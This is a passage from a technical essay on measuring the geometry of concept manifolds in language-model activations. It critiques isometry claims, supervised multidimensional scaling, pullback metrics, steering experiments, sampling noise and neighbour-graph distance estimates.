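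A correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. Over all pairs of years in the century, the two distances have a correlation of about 0.93 with each other, so a model that followed the logarithm exactly would still score 0.93 against |x − y|. Changing the reference year from 2019 to 2040 hardly affects the correlation at all. The lengths of separate stretches of the timeline differ much more:

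| Distance | Correlation with the 2019 version | 1989–1999 ÷ 1900–1910 | 1969–1999 ÷ 1900–1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of years | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Logarithm, reference year 2040 | 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| Logarithm, reference year 2019 | 1 | 4.6 | 1.06 |

The GPT-2 result is therefore good evidence that the recovered curve stretches recent years, but poor evidence for 2019 in particular.

### Dates and colours

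For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues used an OpenAI text embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. They embedded all 365 dates, from "1st January" to "31st December", and projected the vectors onto a few principal components. Distance along the manifold then had a correlation of 0.97 with the circular distance between dates, min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|). Cosine similarity didn't follow the circular distance for dates far apart, which the theorem allows. The fit for dates is more convincing than the one for years because the circular distance was the natural choice from the start.

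The colours came from a large online survey of colour names, and the distance was the angle between two hues on the colour wheel. Modell and colleagues call isometry only weakly plausible for this data. The choice of distance may well be the reason, since hue ignores how dark or vivid a colour is, so a dark red and a bright red can be at distance zero. Modell and colleagues had removed pale and very bright colours, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In later work, Modell describes colour as a three-dimensional shape, either a cylinder or a cube. Equal steps in hue also don't look equally large to people. Until someone tries a better distance, we can't conclude much about the embedding from the weak fit.

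### Distances chosen after the fact

Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithm only after |x − y| had failed, and a distance chosen this way can fit by construction. If an open curve has the years in the right order, and h(z) is the length of the curve from its start to year z, then |h(x) − h(y)| is a valid distance between years x and y, and the curve matches it exactly. Every such curve is therefore isometric to some timeline. Having many data points does little to prevent this. A hundred years give 4,950 pairs, but lengths along a curve add up, so the 99 lengths between consecutive years determine the distances for all the pairs.

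The logarithm is far less flexible than h. Its only adjustable number is the reference year, which Modell and colleagues set to 2019 using information from outside the data. But many other functions also place recent years farther apart than earlier ones, and Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm and evaluated it on the same hundred years. 2017 would also be a natural reference year, since GPT-2's training text contains no links posted after December 2017.

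An analyst can answer this objection by testing the distance on values that were not used to choose it. One test would choose the reference year using only 1900 to 1969 and then predict the length of the stretch from 1969 to 1999, where the candidates in the table disagree widely. Holding out every second year would be too easy a test, because neighbouring steps have similar lengths. New prompts can also serve as held-out data. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) averages activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 in five languages and three date formats, joins consecutive years with line segments, and examines whether the segments point in the same direction. The segments' lengths would also give h directly, so an analyst could choose a distance on English dates and test it on German or Arabic ones.

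If the stretching centres on the model's present, it should shift in newer models, whose training data ends later. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with three distances: the difference between the logarithms of the two years, the number of digits that have to change, and a logarithmic distance from a reference year, fixed at 2025. The reference-year distance fitted best in six of the ten models whose ratings showed any relationship. When the prompt called the same values numbers instead of years, the difference between the logarithms fitted best in nine of the twelve models. The reference point therefore seems to depend on the model reading the digits as a date.

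This only partly supports the GPT-2 result. The best R² for years was 0.63, whereas a correlation of 0.99 corresponds to an R² of 0.98, though ratings are likely to be noisier than distances along a curve. The fits also used 2025 as the reference year for every model, so they can't show whether the reference year depends on the training data. Li and colleagues estimated the reference year separately by finding where each model rated neighbouring years as least alike. They got 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data run to late 2023. Their formula also gives wrong distances near the reference year. For years on opposite sides of 2025, it adds the logarithms of their distances from 2025. Since 2024 and 2026 are each one year away and log 1 = 0, the formula puts them at distance zero from each other.

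The most convincing reply would be to predict the distance before looking at the activations. Karkada and colleagues' theory makes this possible because it derives the curve from word counts. In its idealised form, the theory assumes that co-occurrence depends only on the interval between years, and the timeline consists of waves that are symmetric or antisymmetric about its midpoint. Dropping the fast waves can make the steps unequal, but it must affect the 1900s and the 1990s equally, so the idealised theory can't explain the one-sided stretching in GPT-2. To predict that stretching, an analyst would need the actual counts from the training text, which may contain much more about recent decades.

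Another option is to assign no distance, as with Modell's Manifold Probe, and read the spacing off the recovered curve. The labels still affect the result somewhat, because the probe's smoothness penalty measures bending per calendar year. Relabelling the years by log(2019 − year) would change which functions count as smooth.

### Scoring rival shapes

Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) replaces a single assumed distance with a contest between several. Federico Tiblias and colleagues introduced it in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. For each candidate distance d, the method looks for a linear map W that minimises

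Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)², summed over all pairs of examples

where xᵢ is an activation and yᵢ is its label, such as a date. Solving this exactly is expensive, so the researchers use two steps. Classical multidimensional scaling first turns the table of ideal distances into coordinates for an ideal shape. A ridge regression then predicts those coordinates from the activations. The score is the stress on held-out examples,

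S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better.

The study compared seven candidate shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally distant clusters. Its prompts described three people and asked a question about them, such as who was the oldest. Separate datasets covered dates, durations, frequencies, times of day and events of the twentieth century. The study tested eight models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. Because the scores of different shapes were often close, it used repeated cross-validation and, for all but the largest model, 500 bootstrap samples.

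A circle fitted dates best in every model. A logarithmic line fitted durations and frequencies best, but the researchers had spaced those labels roughly logarithmically and warn that this may explain the result. The best shape also depended on the question, so a concept may have no single correct distance, even within one model. The same birthdays formed a circle when the question was who was oldest, but clusters when it was who was born in a particular season.

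For events of the twentieth century, the semicircular distance scored highest in six of the eight models, and the other two answered only 1% of the questions correctly. With the century scaled to length one, this distance is 2 sin(π|x − y|/2), the straight-line distance between evenly spaced points on a half circle. Along the arc, the distance between these points is proportional to |x − y|. SMDS compares straight-line distances, while Modell and colleagues compare path lengths, so the result is compatible with an evenly spaced timeline that bends and is not further evidence against |x − y|. Similarly, for cities, straight-line distances through the globe scored higher than distances over its surface in all three models tested (2.29 against 2.12 in Llama 3.2 3B), though both describe the same globe.

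The map W can also stretch some directions and discard others, so it can turn an ellipse in the activations into a circle. A high score shows that a linear readout can produce the candidate shape, but the manifold may have a different shape in the full activation space.

SMDS ranks the candidate distances even if all of them are wrong, and one can still win by a statistically significant margin. The seven candidates did not include the distance based on log(2019 − year), for example. The logarithmic candidates use the logarithm of the label itself, which stretches the early years instead of the recent ones. Such a gap can't be reliably detected from the score. If a model placed the years on a line spaced exactly by log(2019 − year), without any noise, the evenly spaced line would score about 3.0, which is higher than the best score any shape reached for twentieth-century events (2.64).

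Shuffling the labels doesn't show whether the chosen distance is right. Tiblias and colleagues found that shuffling reduced the circle's score for dates in Llama 3.2 3B from 1.93 to about 1.0. This rules out the possibility that the method finds circles in any data, but a wrong distance close to the right one would pass the same check.

In one dataset, the question only distinguished warm months from cold ones. Two labels give only one distance to match, so six of the seven candidate shapes received identical scores. The seventh, a circle, failed because the labels 0 and 1 are the same point on it. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that when no single shape scores best, analysts should look for new hypotheses. They may still need new hypotheses when one shape clearly scores best, because it has only been compared with the other shapes on the list.

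The errors for individual pairs are more informative than the total error. If held-out distances between recent years are consistently too long and those between early years too short, the assumed spacing is probably wrong, and the pattern suggests how to change it. The new distance then needs testing on fresh data.

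## Choosing the wrong distance in activation space

An isometry test also needs a distance between activations. The usual choice, straight-line distance, weights every direction in activation space equally. But a move in one direction can change the model's answer while an equally long move in another leaves it unchanged. The alternatives are cosine similarity, distance along a fitted manifold, and the pullback metric, which weights each direction by its effect on the model's output.

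### Four measures for one pair of days

In a toy model, the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Every activation also contains the same extra vector, of length 5 and perpendicular to the circle, which represents something all the prompts share, such as their format. To answer a question, the model gives each day a score, or logit, equal to four times the inner product of the activation with that day's position on the circle. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At Monday's activation, Monday gets 69%, and Tuesday and Sunday get 15% each.

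| Measure | Monday to Tuesday | Monday to Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| Cosine similarity without the extra vector | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Cosine similarity with the extra vector | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance along the circle | 0.90 | 2.69 |
| Pullback length, moving along the circle | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Pullback length, moving in a straight line | 1.62 | 3.45 |

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. The constant shift that averaging leaves behind doesn't affect distances, but it can change every cosine. Here it makes days on opposite sides of the week look almost identical. Subtracting the mean activation helps, but the cosines then depend on which inputs went into the mean. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on vector length, so it can't capture the intensity that makes the real weekday shape a cone.

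Straight-line distance and distance along the circle nearly agree for neighbouring days and diverge for distant ones. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) generalizes this to manifolds of bounded curvature, where the gap between a straight line and the shortest path along the manifold shrinks with the square of the distance between the endpoints.

Both distances can change even when the model's outputs don't, a weakness that Picozzi (2026) treats as fundamental in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. If we stretch one axis of a layer threefold and adjust the next layer to undo it, the outputs stay exactly the same, but the circle of weekdays becomes an ellipse with unequal steps. The model's behaviour therefore can't determine which activation distances are right, although the particular coordinates of a trained model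 aren't arbitrary. Picozzi compared how ten models order pairs of texts from near to far, and found an average rank correlation of 0.62 using mid-layer activations and 0.88 using output distributions.

### The pullback formula

The pullback metric measures a small move δ by how much it changes the output distribution. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For small moves,

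KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀΣJ

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per output token and one column per number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that number, through all the remaining layers. The matrix Σ is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the list of output probabilities. If a small move δ in activation space changes the logits by v = Jδ, then vᵀΣv is the variance of those changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Raising every logit equally therefore adds nothing to the variance, and changing the logit of a very unlikely token adds little. In terms of the original move, this variance is δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀΣJ. The pullback length of a longer path is the sum of √(δᵀGδ) over many short steps.

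Suppose that an activation has two numbers and the model is choosing between Monday (49%), Tuesday (49%) and Saturday (2%). Increasing the first number by 1 raises Monday's logit by 1 and lowers Tuesday's by 1. Increasing the second by 1 raises only Saturday's logit, also by 1. Then

G = [0.98, 0; 0, 0.0196]

A move of length 0.2 along the first axis raises Monday's probability from 49% to 59% and lowers Tuesday's from 49% to 39%. A move of the same length along the second axis raises Saturday's probability from 2% to 2.4%. The KL divergence is about 50 times as large for the first move. A factor of 2 comes from J, because the first move changes two logits and the second changes one. The other factor of 25 comes from Σ, because Saturday is so unlikely.

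The formula predicts KL well for small moves in real models. In 99 measurements across 11 models, Picozzi found that the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

### The measured departure from Euclidean geometry

If G were a multiple of the identity matrix, straight-line distance would be right up to a constant factor. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measured how far it is from that in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They computed G exactly for 100 contexts at each of four layers and found the multiple cI that came closest to it. The remaining mismatch, relative to the size of G, was

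min ‖G − cI‖ / ‖G‖ = √(1 − PR/768), where PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G, and PR is roughly the number of effective directions. On a scale from 0 (perfectly Euclidean) to a limit of 1, the median mismatch was 0.996 at layer 3, 0.994 at layer 6, 0.978 at layer 9 and 0.980 at layer 11. An entropy-based count gave 18 effective directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11.

Larger models are at least as concentrated. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found medians of 23 to 47 effective directions, about 1% of the available dimensions, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found only three to six in two 8-billion-parameter models, probably in part because they chose contexts where the model was selecting between a few verb forms.

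These figures cover all directions in activation space, so they don't mean that distances along a manifold are 98% wrong. If G treated a tenth of all directions alike and ignored the rest, the mismatch would already be 0.95. A curve's pullback length depends only on the output's sensitivity to movement along the curve, and the curve's proportions are distorted only if that sensitivity varies along it. At Monday in the toy model, a move along the circle has about twice the pullback length of an equal move towards the centre, and a change in the extra vector has zero pullback length. But sensitivity along the circle varies by only about 10%, so distance along the circle is nearly proportional to pullback length.

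Wang and colleagues used the metric G to steer a verb's form, for instance from "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens shifted. Replacing G with the identity, which gives straight-line distance, increased this side effect by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 small, and by 1.79 and 2.45 at the early and middle layers of the two larger models. About three quarters of the way through the larger models, the difference was no longer significant. A sparse autoencoder's training loss also uses straight-line error, so it can be low even when the autoencoder doesn't preserve output geometry, as Zaher and colleagues note.

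### Comparing activations with outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues approached the same problem by comparing distances along their activation spline for Llama 3.1 8B with distances along a second curve fitted to the model's outputs. To build the output curve, they summed the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, put all remaining probability into an "other" category, and averaged the distributions for prompts with the same correct answer.

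They measured the difference between two output distributions p and q with the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For small changes, the KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so Hellinger lengths and pullback lengths agree up to a constant factor. Taking square roots places every distribution on a sphere of radius 1. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the output spline in a flat plane touching the sphere and then mapped it back, so that every point on the curve is a valid distribution.

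Hellinger distance also saturates. A confident "Monday" is almost 1 away from a confident "Tuesday" and almost 1 away from a confident "Thursday". Distances along the output curve don't saturate, because they add up the steps in between. The correlations with those distances were:

| Task | Values | Source of the order | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
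| Weekdays | 7 | Activations | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | Activations | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | Analysts | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | Analysts | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, but the two highest correlations are the weakest evidence for this. Suppose each age had its own direction in activation space, perpendicular to all the others, and the model answered every question with complete certainty. All straight-line distances would then be equal, as would all Hellinger distances, so neither space would show which ages are close together. But an analyst who joined the points in order of age would still get two curves with nearly equal steps. Distance along each curve would be almost proportional to the difference in age, and the correlation would be close to 1. It would be just as high if the analyst joined both sets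 of points in the same shuffled order.

Real activations for ages presumably have more structure than that, but a correlation of 0.999 can't show it. The contrast with 0.36 is also partly a result of the method, which compares a straight-line distance in one space with a distance along a curve in the other. Using straight-line distances in both spaces would be fairer. Repeating the analysis with a shuffled order would show how much of the correlation comes from the procedure.

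The correlations are also high because the pairs overlap. As with the years in GPT-2, a small number of steps (here 90 per curve) determines the distances for all 4,095 pairs. If all the steps on one curve were equal and those on the other alternated between 1 and 3 units, the correlation over all the pairs would still be 0.9999. A gradual trend is easier to detect, since steps that grew steadily by about a fifth from one end to the other would lower the correlation to 0.999. Correlating the 90 individual steps would be a much stricter test, because they don't overlap.

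The weekday result is more convincing, since the order came from the activations and even straight-line distances correlate at 0.89. Wurgaft and colleagues also left out pairs of points on the same path between two days, and including those pairs would have inflated the result. Still, each curve has only seven measured points. If one gap between neighboring days were a quarter longer than the other six, the correlation with an evenly spaced loop over the 21 pairs of days would still be 0.99.

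The correlation of 0.89 for the months of the year is too low to support even an approximate isometry. The string of seven beads with three doubled gaps is clearly not isometric to the week, yet it has a correlation of 0.83 with an evenly spaced loop.

Two other results have similar problems. For words that a prompt arranges on a 5 × 5 grid, the correlation was 0.99 along the fitted surfaces and 0.90 for straight lines, but the researchers supplied the grid coordinates when fitting both surfaces. In the network that predicts video of a car, the corresponding correlations were 0.996 and 0.06. The researchers computed the "outputs" there as probabilities based on the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position, so some agreement was guaranteed.

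### Steering in both directions

Interventions can show whether the activation curve is causally connected to the output curve. In the first experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose pairs of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, and moved the activation from one value's centroid to the other's in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line. They averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the spline, probability passed from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. Along straight lines, it jumped between values that aren't adjacent, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value.

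The score for a path is the sum of −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) over its steps, where p is the output distribution at each step and q is the nearest distribution on the output curve. Each term is zero when p and q are identical, so a lower total means the outputs stayed closer to ones the model produces naturally.

The second experiment went in the opposite direction: Wurgaft and colleagues took 20 distributions along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and could adjust only the top 32 principal components. They measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation spline, using an R² that is 1 for a perfect match.

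| Task | Distance from natural outputs: spline | Distance from natural outputs: straight line | R² with spline: searched path | R² with spline: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The second experiment is stronger. Eight output probabilities don't determine 32 activation components, so many different paths could have produced the weekday outputs. The search had no access to the spline and began on a straight line, yet the path it found bent towards the spline. The match is far from complete, especially for ages. The R² also doesn't measure deviations outside the few directions in which the spline path extends.

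The first experiment confounds the steering path with how much of the activation is replaced. Steering along the spline replaced only the top 64 principal components of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the unnatural outputs from straight-line steering may therefore come from erasing the prompt's information outside those components. A straight line within the same 64 components would have been a cleaner comparison.

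Neither experiment tests isometry directly. The scores measure whether the outputs stay near the right curve, not how quickly they move along it. A path could score perfectly while spending 45 of its 50 steps at Tuesday and covering the other days in the last five. An analyst could test for isometry with the existing data by taking equally spaced points on the activation spline, intervening at each one, and checking whether the Hellinger distances between successive outputs are also equal. This test needs no Jacobian or separately fitted output curve, but it doesn't show whether the model ever reaches the points between centroids by itself.

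The geometry based on natural activations agrees with the one based on the pullback metric only if the outputs have to stay on the fitted output curve. Wurgaft and colleagues present the agreement between the two experiments as agreement between these geometries, which requires that restriction. Without it, the straight line from Monday to Thursday in the toy model is shorter than the path around the circle (a pullback length of 3.45 against 5.00), because the outputs can pass through mixtures of days instead of visiting Tuesday and Wednesday. In the car experiment, the recovered activations also left the manifold when the target was the shortest path through all possible distributions, and they returned to it as the researchers pushed the target towards natural outputs.

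In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four language tasks without labelled centroids or a supplied order. They trained an encoder so that straight-line distances in its space matched Hellinger distances between outputs, then used it to choose steering paths. On the same naturalness score, these paths beat the better of the two existing methods by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but did worse for letters and ages. Output distances can therefore provide a useful geometry when there are few possible answers, but the labelled spline still helps when there are many.

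### Costs of the pullback metric

The pullback metric changes with the prompt, even if J stays the same. If the model in the three-day example split its probability between Monday and Saturday instead, the two moves would have almost equal effects rather than differing by a factor of 50. If it gave Monday a probability of 99.8%, the first entry of G would fall from 0.98 to 0.005. So the distance between the same two activations can be large when the model's output probability is spread out and nearly zero when it is concentrated on one answer.

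J also changes with context. Shafran and Geva calculated which direction would most increase a concept's probability in different contexts. In most of their models, the directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.2, even in later layers. A direction taken from another context achieved at most 40% of the local direction's alignment. An analyst who wants one metric for "weekdays" has to average G over many prompts, and the result may not describe any of them well.

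G also depends on the choice of layer, because it combines the effects of all later layers. In GPT-2 small, the number of effective directions was about seven times as large at layer 11 as at layer 3. A difference in pullback length between layers could therefore come from a change in the manifold or from a change in how later layers process it.

The analyst also has to choose which outputs to include. If these are the seven weekdays and "other", their probabilities have only seven degrees of freedom, so at least 4,089 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions have no pullback length. Wurgaft and colleagues' formal definition adds a small multiple of the identity, εI, to give every direction some length. Oozeer and colleagues point out that this term is a structural part of the metric, not just a numerical convenience. It restores a scaled-down straight-line distance in the directions that don't affect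 the chosen outputs.

Pullback distance ignores directions in activation space that don't affect the chosen outputs, but those directions may contain the feature under study. When a model predicts the word "the" in a sentence about Wednesday, the day may have almost no effect on the prediction, so the pullback distance between Wednesday and Thursday would be almost zero. The model may still use the day five words later. Shafran and Geva partly address this by adding up effects over later positions, but any fixed set of positions and outputs can miss some uses. A pullback distance of zero therefore doesn't show that the model represents two values identically.

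Computing G also takes a lot of compute. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues estimate that the full Jacobian would take thousands of passes through the later layers at every steering step. Their approximation keeps the 50 strongest directions, and its setup takes the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes for each case. That is practical for a few centroids, but much less so for every point on a finely divided curve in every prompt.

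## Too few and too noisy samples

An analyst estimates points in activation space from a limited number of prompts, so the distances between them contain error under any distance measure. Recording more activations reduces part of the error in the points, but not the bias from other features that vary with the concept. Random noise blurs the recovered curve and also makes distances too long, and it distorts short distances more than long ones.

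### Noise lengthens distances

Let s be the scatter of the activations for one value, such as Wednesday, measured as the root-mean-square distance between a single activation and the mean over all possible prompts. A centroid of n independent prompts misses that mean by an error vector e, whose squared length averages s²/n. If v is the true difference between the means for two days, the measured difference is v + e₁ − e₂, and its expected squared length is

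E‖v + e₁ − e₂‖² = ‖v‖² + 2s²/n

The errors average to zero and are independent of each other, so the cross terms vanish, but the squared lengths of e₁ and e₂ remain.

Take the toy model in which the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and suppose that s = 2. The root-mean-square distances between centroids are then:

| Prompts per day | Neighbouring days | Days three apart | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
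| 7 | 1.38 | 2.22 | 1.6 |
| 28 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 0.93 | 1.98 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.2 |

Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday experiment used seven prompts per day. With that number, neighbouring days appear 59% too far apart, while days three apart appear only 14% too far apart. As the noise grows, the days look less like a circle and more like a set of equally distant points.

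Sampling noise distorts lengths along a curve most, because they are sums of short steps. Suppose a model places the years 1900 to 2000 on a straight line 10 units long, and an analyst records 100 prompts per year, again with s = 2. Joining one centroid per decade gives a length of about 10.4. Joining all the years gives about 30, because each true step of 0.1 measures about 0.3. Uneven sampling also distorts the spacing, since steps between neighboring years with only 25 prompts each measure about 0.57, nearly twice as long as the others. An analyst could easily mistake this for wider spacing in the model.

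A cross-validated distance removes the bias. The analyst splits the prompts for each value into two halves and computes a centroid from each half, a₁ and b₁ for the first value and a₂ and b₂ for the second. The estimate of the squared distance is

(a₁ − a₂) · (b₁ − b₂)

The expected value of the cross-validated squared distance is exactly ‖v‖², because the errors in the two halves are independent and their product averages zero. For neighbouring days with seven prompts each, the ordinary squared distance averages 1.90, while the cross-validated one averages the true value, 0.75. Averaged over all possible splits, the cross-validated estimate equals the ordinary squared distance minus the estimated sampling variance, s²/n, of each centroid. Single estimates can be negative, so the analyst should average the squared distances before taking square roots. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023),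 in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, use the same idea for networks whose responses vary at random. They run each input twice and multiply the two responses, so the noise averages out.

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. If the analyst uses the same wordings for every day, any shift that a wording causes equally in all seven days cancels in the differences between days, so s should include only the remaining scatter. Each half of the data also needs the same balance as the full set, but no split of the 49 weekday prompts balances both starting days and increments. The analyst can avoid this problem by writing all 49 prompts in several wordings and keeping all the prompts with a given wording in the same half.

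### Distances from a neighbour graph

Without labels to put the points in order, an analyst can estimate geodesic distance from a graph. The graph links each activation to its K nearest neighbours, or to every activation within a radius ε, and each link's length is the straight-line distance between its ends. The estimated geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path through the links. Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford introduced in 2000, computes these distances and then uses multidimensional scaling to draw a flat map that matches them.

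Straight links between samples on a curve are shorter than the arcs they replace. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are 0.868 apart, so the links add up to 6.07 instead of 6.28, which is 3.3% too short. A straight link across an arc of θ radians has length 2 sin(θ/2), or roughly θ(1 − θ²/24), so the relative error is roughly proportional to the square of the spacing.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that graph distances become accurate when the points are dense enough. Capel, in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the version that Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford published. For any small λ₁, λ₂ and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of points satisfies

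(1 − λ₁) × true distance ≤ graph distance ≤ (1 + λ₂) × true distance

provided that three conditions hold:

- **Curvature:** ε ≤ (2/π) r₀ √(24λ₁), where r₀ is the radius of the manifold's tightest bend. This limits how much each link can cut corners.
- **Separation:** ε < s₀, where s₀ is the minimum branch separation. Points closer than s₀ in a straight line are never more than πr₀ apart along the manifold, so no link can jump across a fold.
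- **Density:** the number of points per unit of volume exceeds log(V / (δη(λ₂ε/16)^q)) / (η(λ₂ε/8)^q), where q is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, V is its volume and η is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in q dimensions.

For a circle of radius 1, with both errors limited to 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the conditions require about 2,350 random points. A sphere of the same radius needs about 380,000. A curve twice as long as the circle needs about 5,000, or about 29,000 if two of its strands come within 0.2 units of each other. These numbers are sufficient but far from necessary, and the guarantee assumes that every point lies exactly on the manifold. In the earlier example, seven evenly spaced points kept the error below 10%, but only because they were joined in the right order.

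Noise in real activations can hide the concept when distances are measured in the full activation space. If each activation also contains fifty other features of length 1, unrelated between prompts, two activations for the same day are about 10 units apart, and two for days on opposite sides of the toy circle are about 10.2 units apart. A graph built from such activations would mostly link prompts with similar contexts, so the analyst has to isolate the feature's subspace before building it.

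### Short circuits

A single false link can make many distances too short. Suppose that the years 1900 to 1999 lie one unit apart along a curve that folds back on itself, and that the graph contains a false link of length 2 between 1910 and 1990. The distance from 1900 to 1999 falls from 99 to 21, and about a third of all pairs of years (1,611 of 4,950) now have a shorter route through the false link. Tightly packed curves such as Haiku's character count are especially prone to this error, because folding brings distant values close together.

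In this example, ranking the years by distance from 1900 would also reverse the order of the years from 1952 to 1990. The rank correlation above 0.99 that Modell and colleagues found for GPT-2's years therefore rules out a false link this large, though not one that skips only a few years. They used the smallest K that kept the graph connected, which was 10 when they ranked the years. That rule doesn't depend on the distance they wanted to test, but it lets the widest gap in the data determine K everywhere, so one thinly sampled stretch adds links across folds elsewhere. If the gap is wider than the space between two folds, the link that connects the graph may also be false.

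Choosing K for the best correlation would be worse, because the analyst would be fitting the graph to the distance being tested. Pruning links by hand carries the same risk, because anyone who knows the calendar will notice links that worsen the fit more readily than links that improve it. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that short circuits can cause enormous errors and that analysts often have to prune the graph manually to get reasonable distances.

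Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, replace this judgement with a rule that needs no labels. For a link between x and y, they match the other neighbours of x to the other neighbours of y so that the average distance between matched points, counted in links, is as small as possible. If that average is W, the curvature of the link is 1 − W. The curvature is 1 if the two groups of neighbours coincide, and −2 if the only route between them crosses the link itself, since matched points are then three links apart.

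A link with strongly negative curvature may be false, but genuine links can have it too. The algorithm therefore removes all such links temporarily and finds the shortest remaining route between the ends of each one. It restores a link unless this route is longer than a threshold proportional to ε. Saidi and colleagues proved that the probability that every false link has a curvature of −1 or less approaches 1 as the noise vanishes. The method outperformed other pruning methods on synthetic shapes and helped with single-cell RNA data. It has two tolerances, which an analyst should set before looking at the concept's distances.

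### How the required sample grows

The conditions on curvature and separation are closely related to the reach, which is the largest r such that every point within r of the manifold has only one nearest point on it. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) equivalently describes the reach as the radius of the largest ball that can roll freely over the manifold. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, and a flat plane has infinite reach. If two strands of a curve pass 0.2 units apart, the curve's reach is at most 0.1, even if each strand bends only gently.

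For manifolds with a given minimum reach, statisticians can work out the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest manifold in that class. This error is usually measured as a Hausdorff distance, the smallest h for which every point of either set lies within h of the other set. Without noise, the minimax error for N random samples falls as N^(−2/q), up to logarithmic factors, where q is the intrinsic dimension. This is because gaps between samples shrink as N^(−1/q), and a smooth manifold departs from a flat patch across a gap by an amount proportional to the square of the gap's width.

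Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, studied noise that is perpendicular to the manifold and always smaller than its reach. The best rate is then N^(−2/(2+q)). Reducing the error to a tenth requires increasing the sample by these factors:

| Intrinsic dimension | No noise | Perpendicular, bounded noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 32 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
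| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

These rates don't depend on the number of dimensions in activation space, which is encouraging when there are 4,096. But the method that achieves the second rate isn't practical, and the error of a simple alternative in the same paper falls only as N^(−1/p), where p is the dimension of the surrounding space. If the surrounding space is a subspace of 64 principal components, halving that error would take about 2⁶⁴ times as many samples.

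Gaussian noise is far worse. In *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss* (2011), Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues proved that the error can't fall faster than 1/log N, where N is the number of samples. At that rate, an analyst with 1,000 samples would need a million to halve the error. The proof compares two manifolds with small ripples of height γ, one the mirror image of the other. Gaussian noise blurs the ripples, and the difference between the two clouds of points shrinks exponentially as 1/γ grows. The number of samples needed to tell them apart therefore grows exponentially.

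Labelled activations avoid most of this difficulty. An analyst who knows which activations belong to Wednesday can average them, and the centroid's error falls as 1/√n whether or not the noise is Gaussian. The slow rates apply to searches through unlabelled activations, including neighbour graphs built from them. Intrinsic dimension also affects these searches. A single concept usually has one to three dimensions, but whole layers have more, and Zaher and colleagues cite findings that this number peaks in the middle layers.

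*Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (2022) shows that recovering the manifold accurately in Hausdorff distance also gives accurate geodesic distances. But the analyst doesn't know the reach in advance. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to study how to estimate it from data. A sparse sample can miss the tightest bend or narrowest gap that determines the reach, making the manifold look easier to recover than it is.

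### Arches and loops from ordered data

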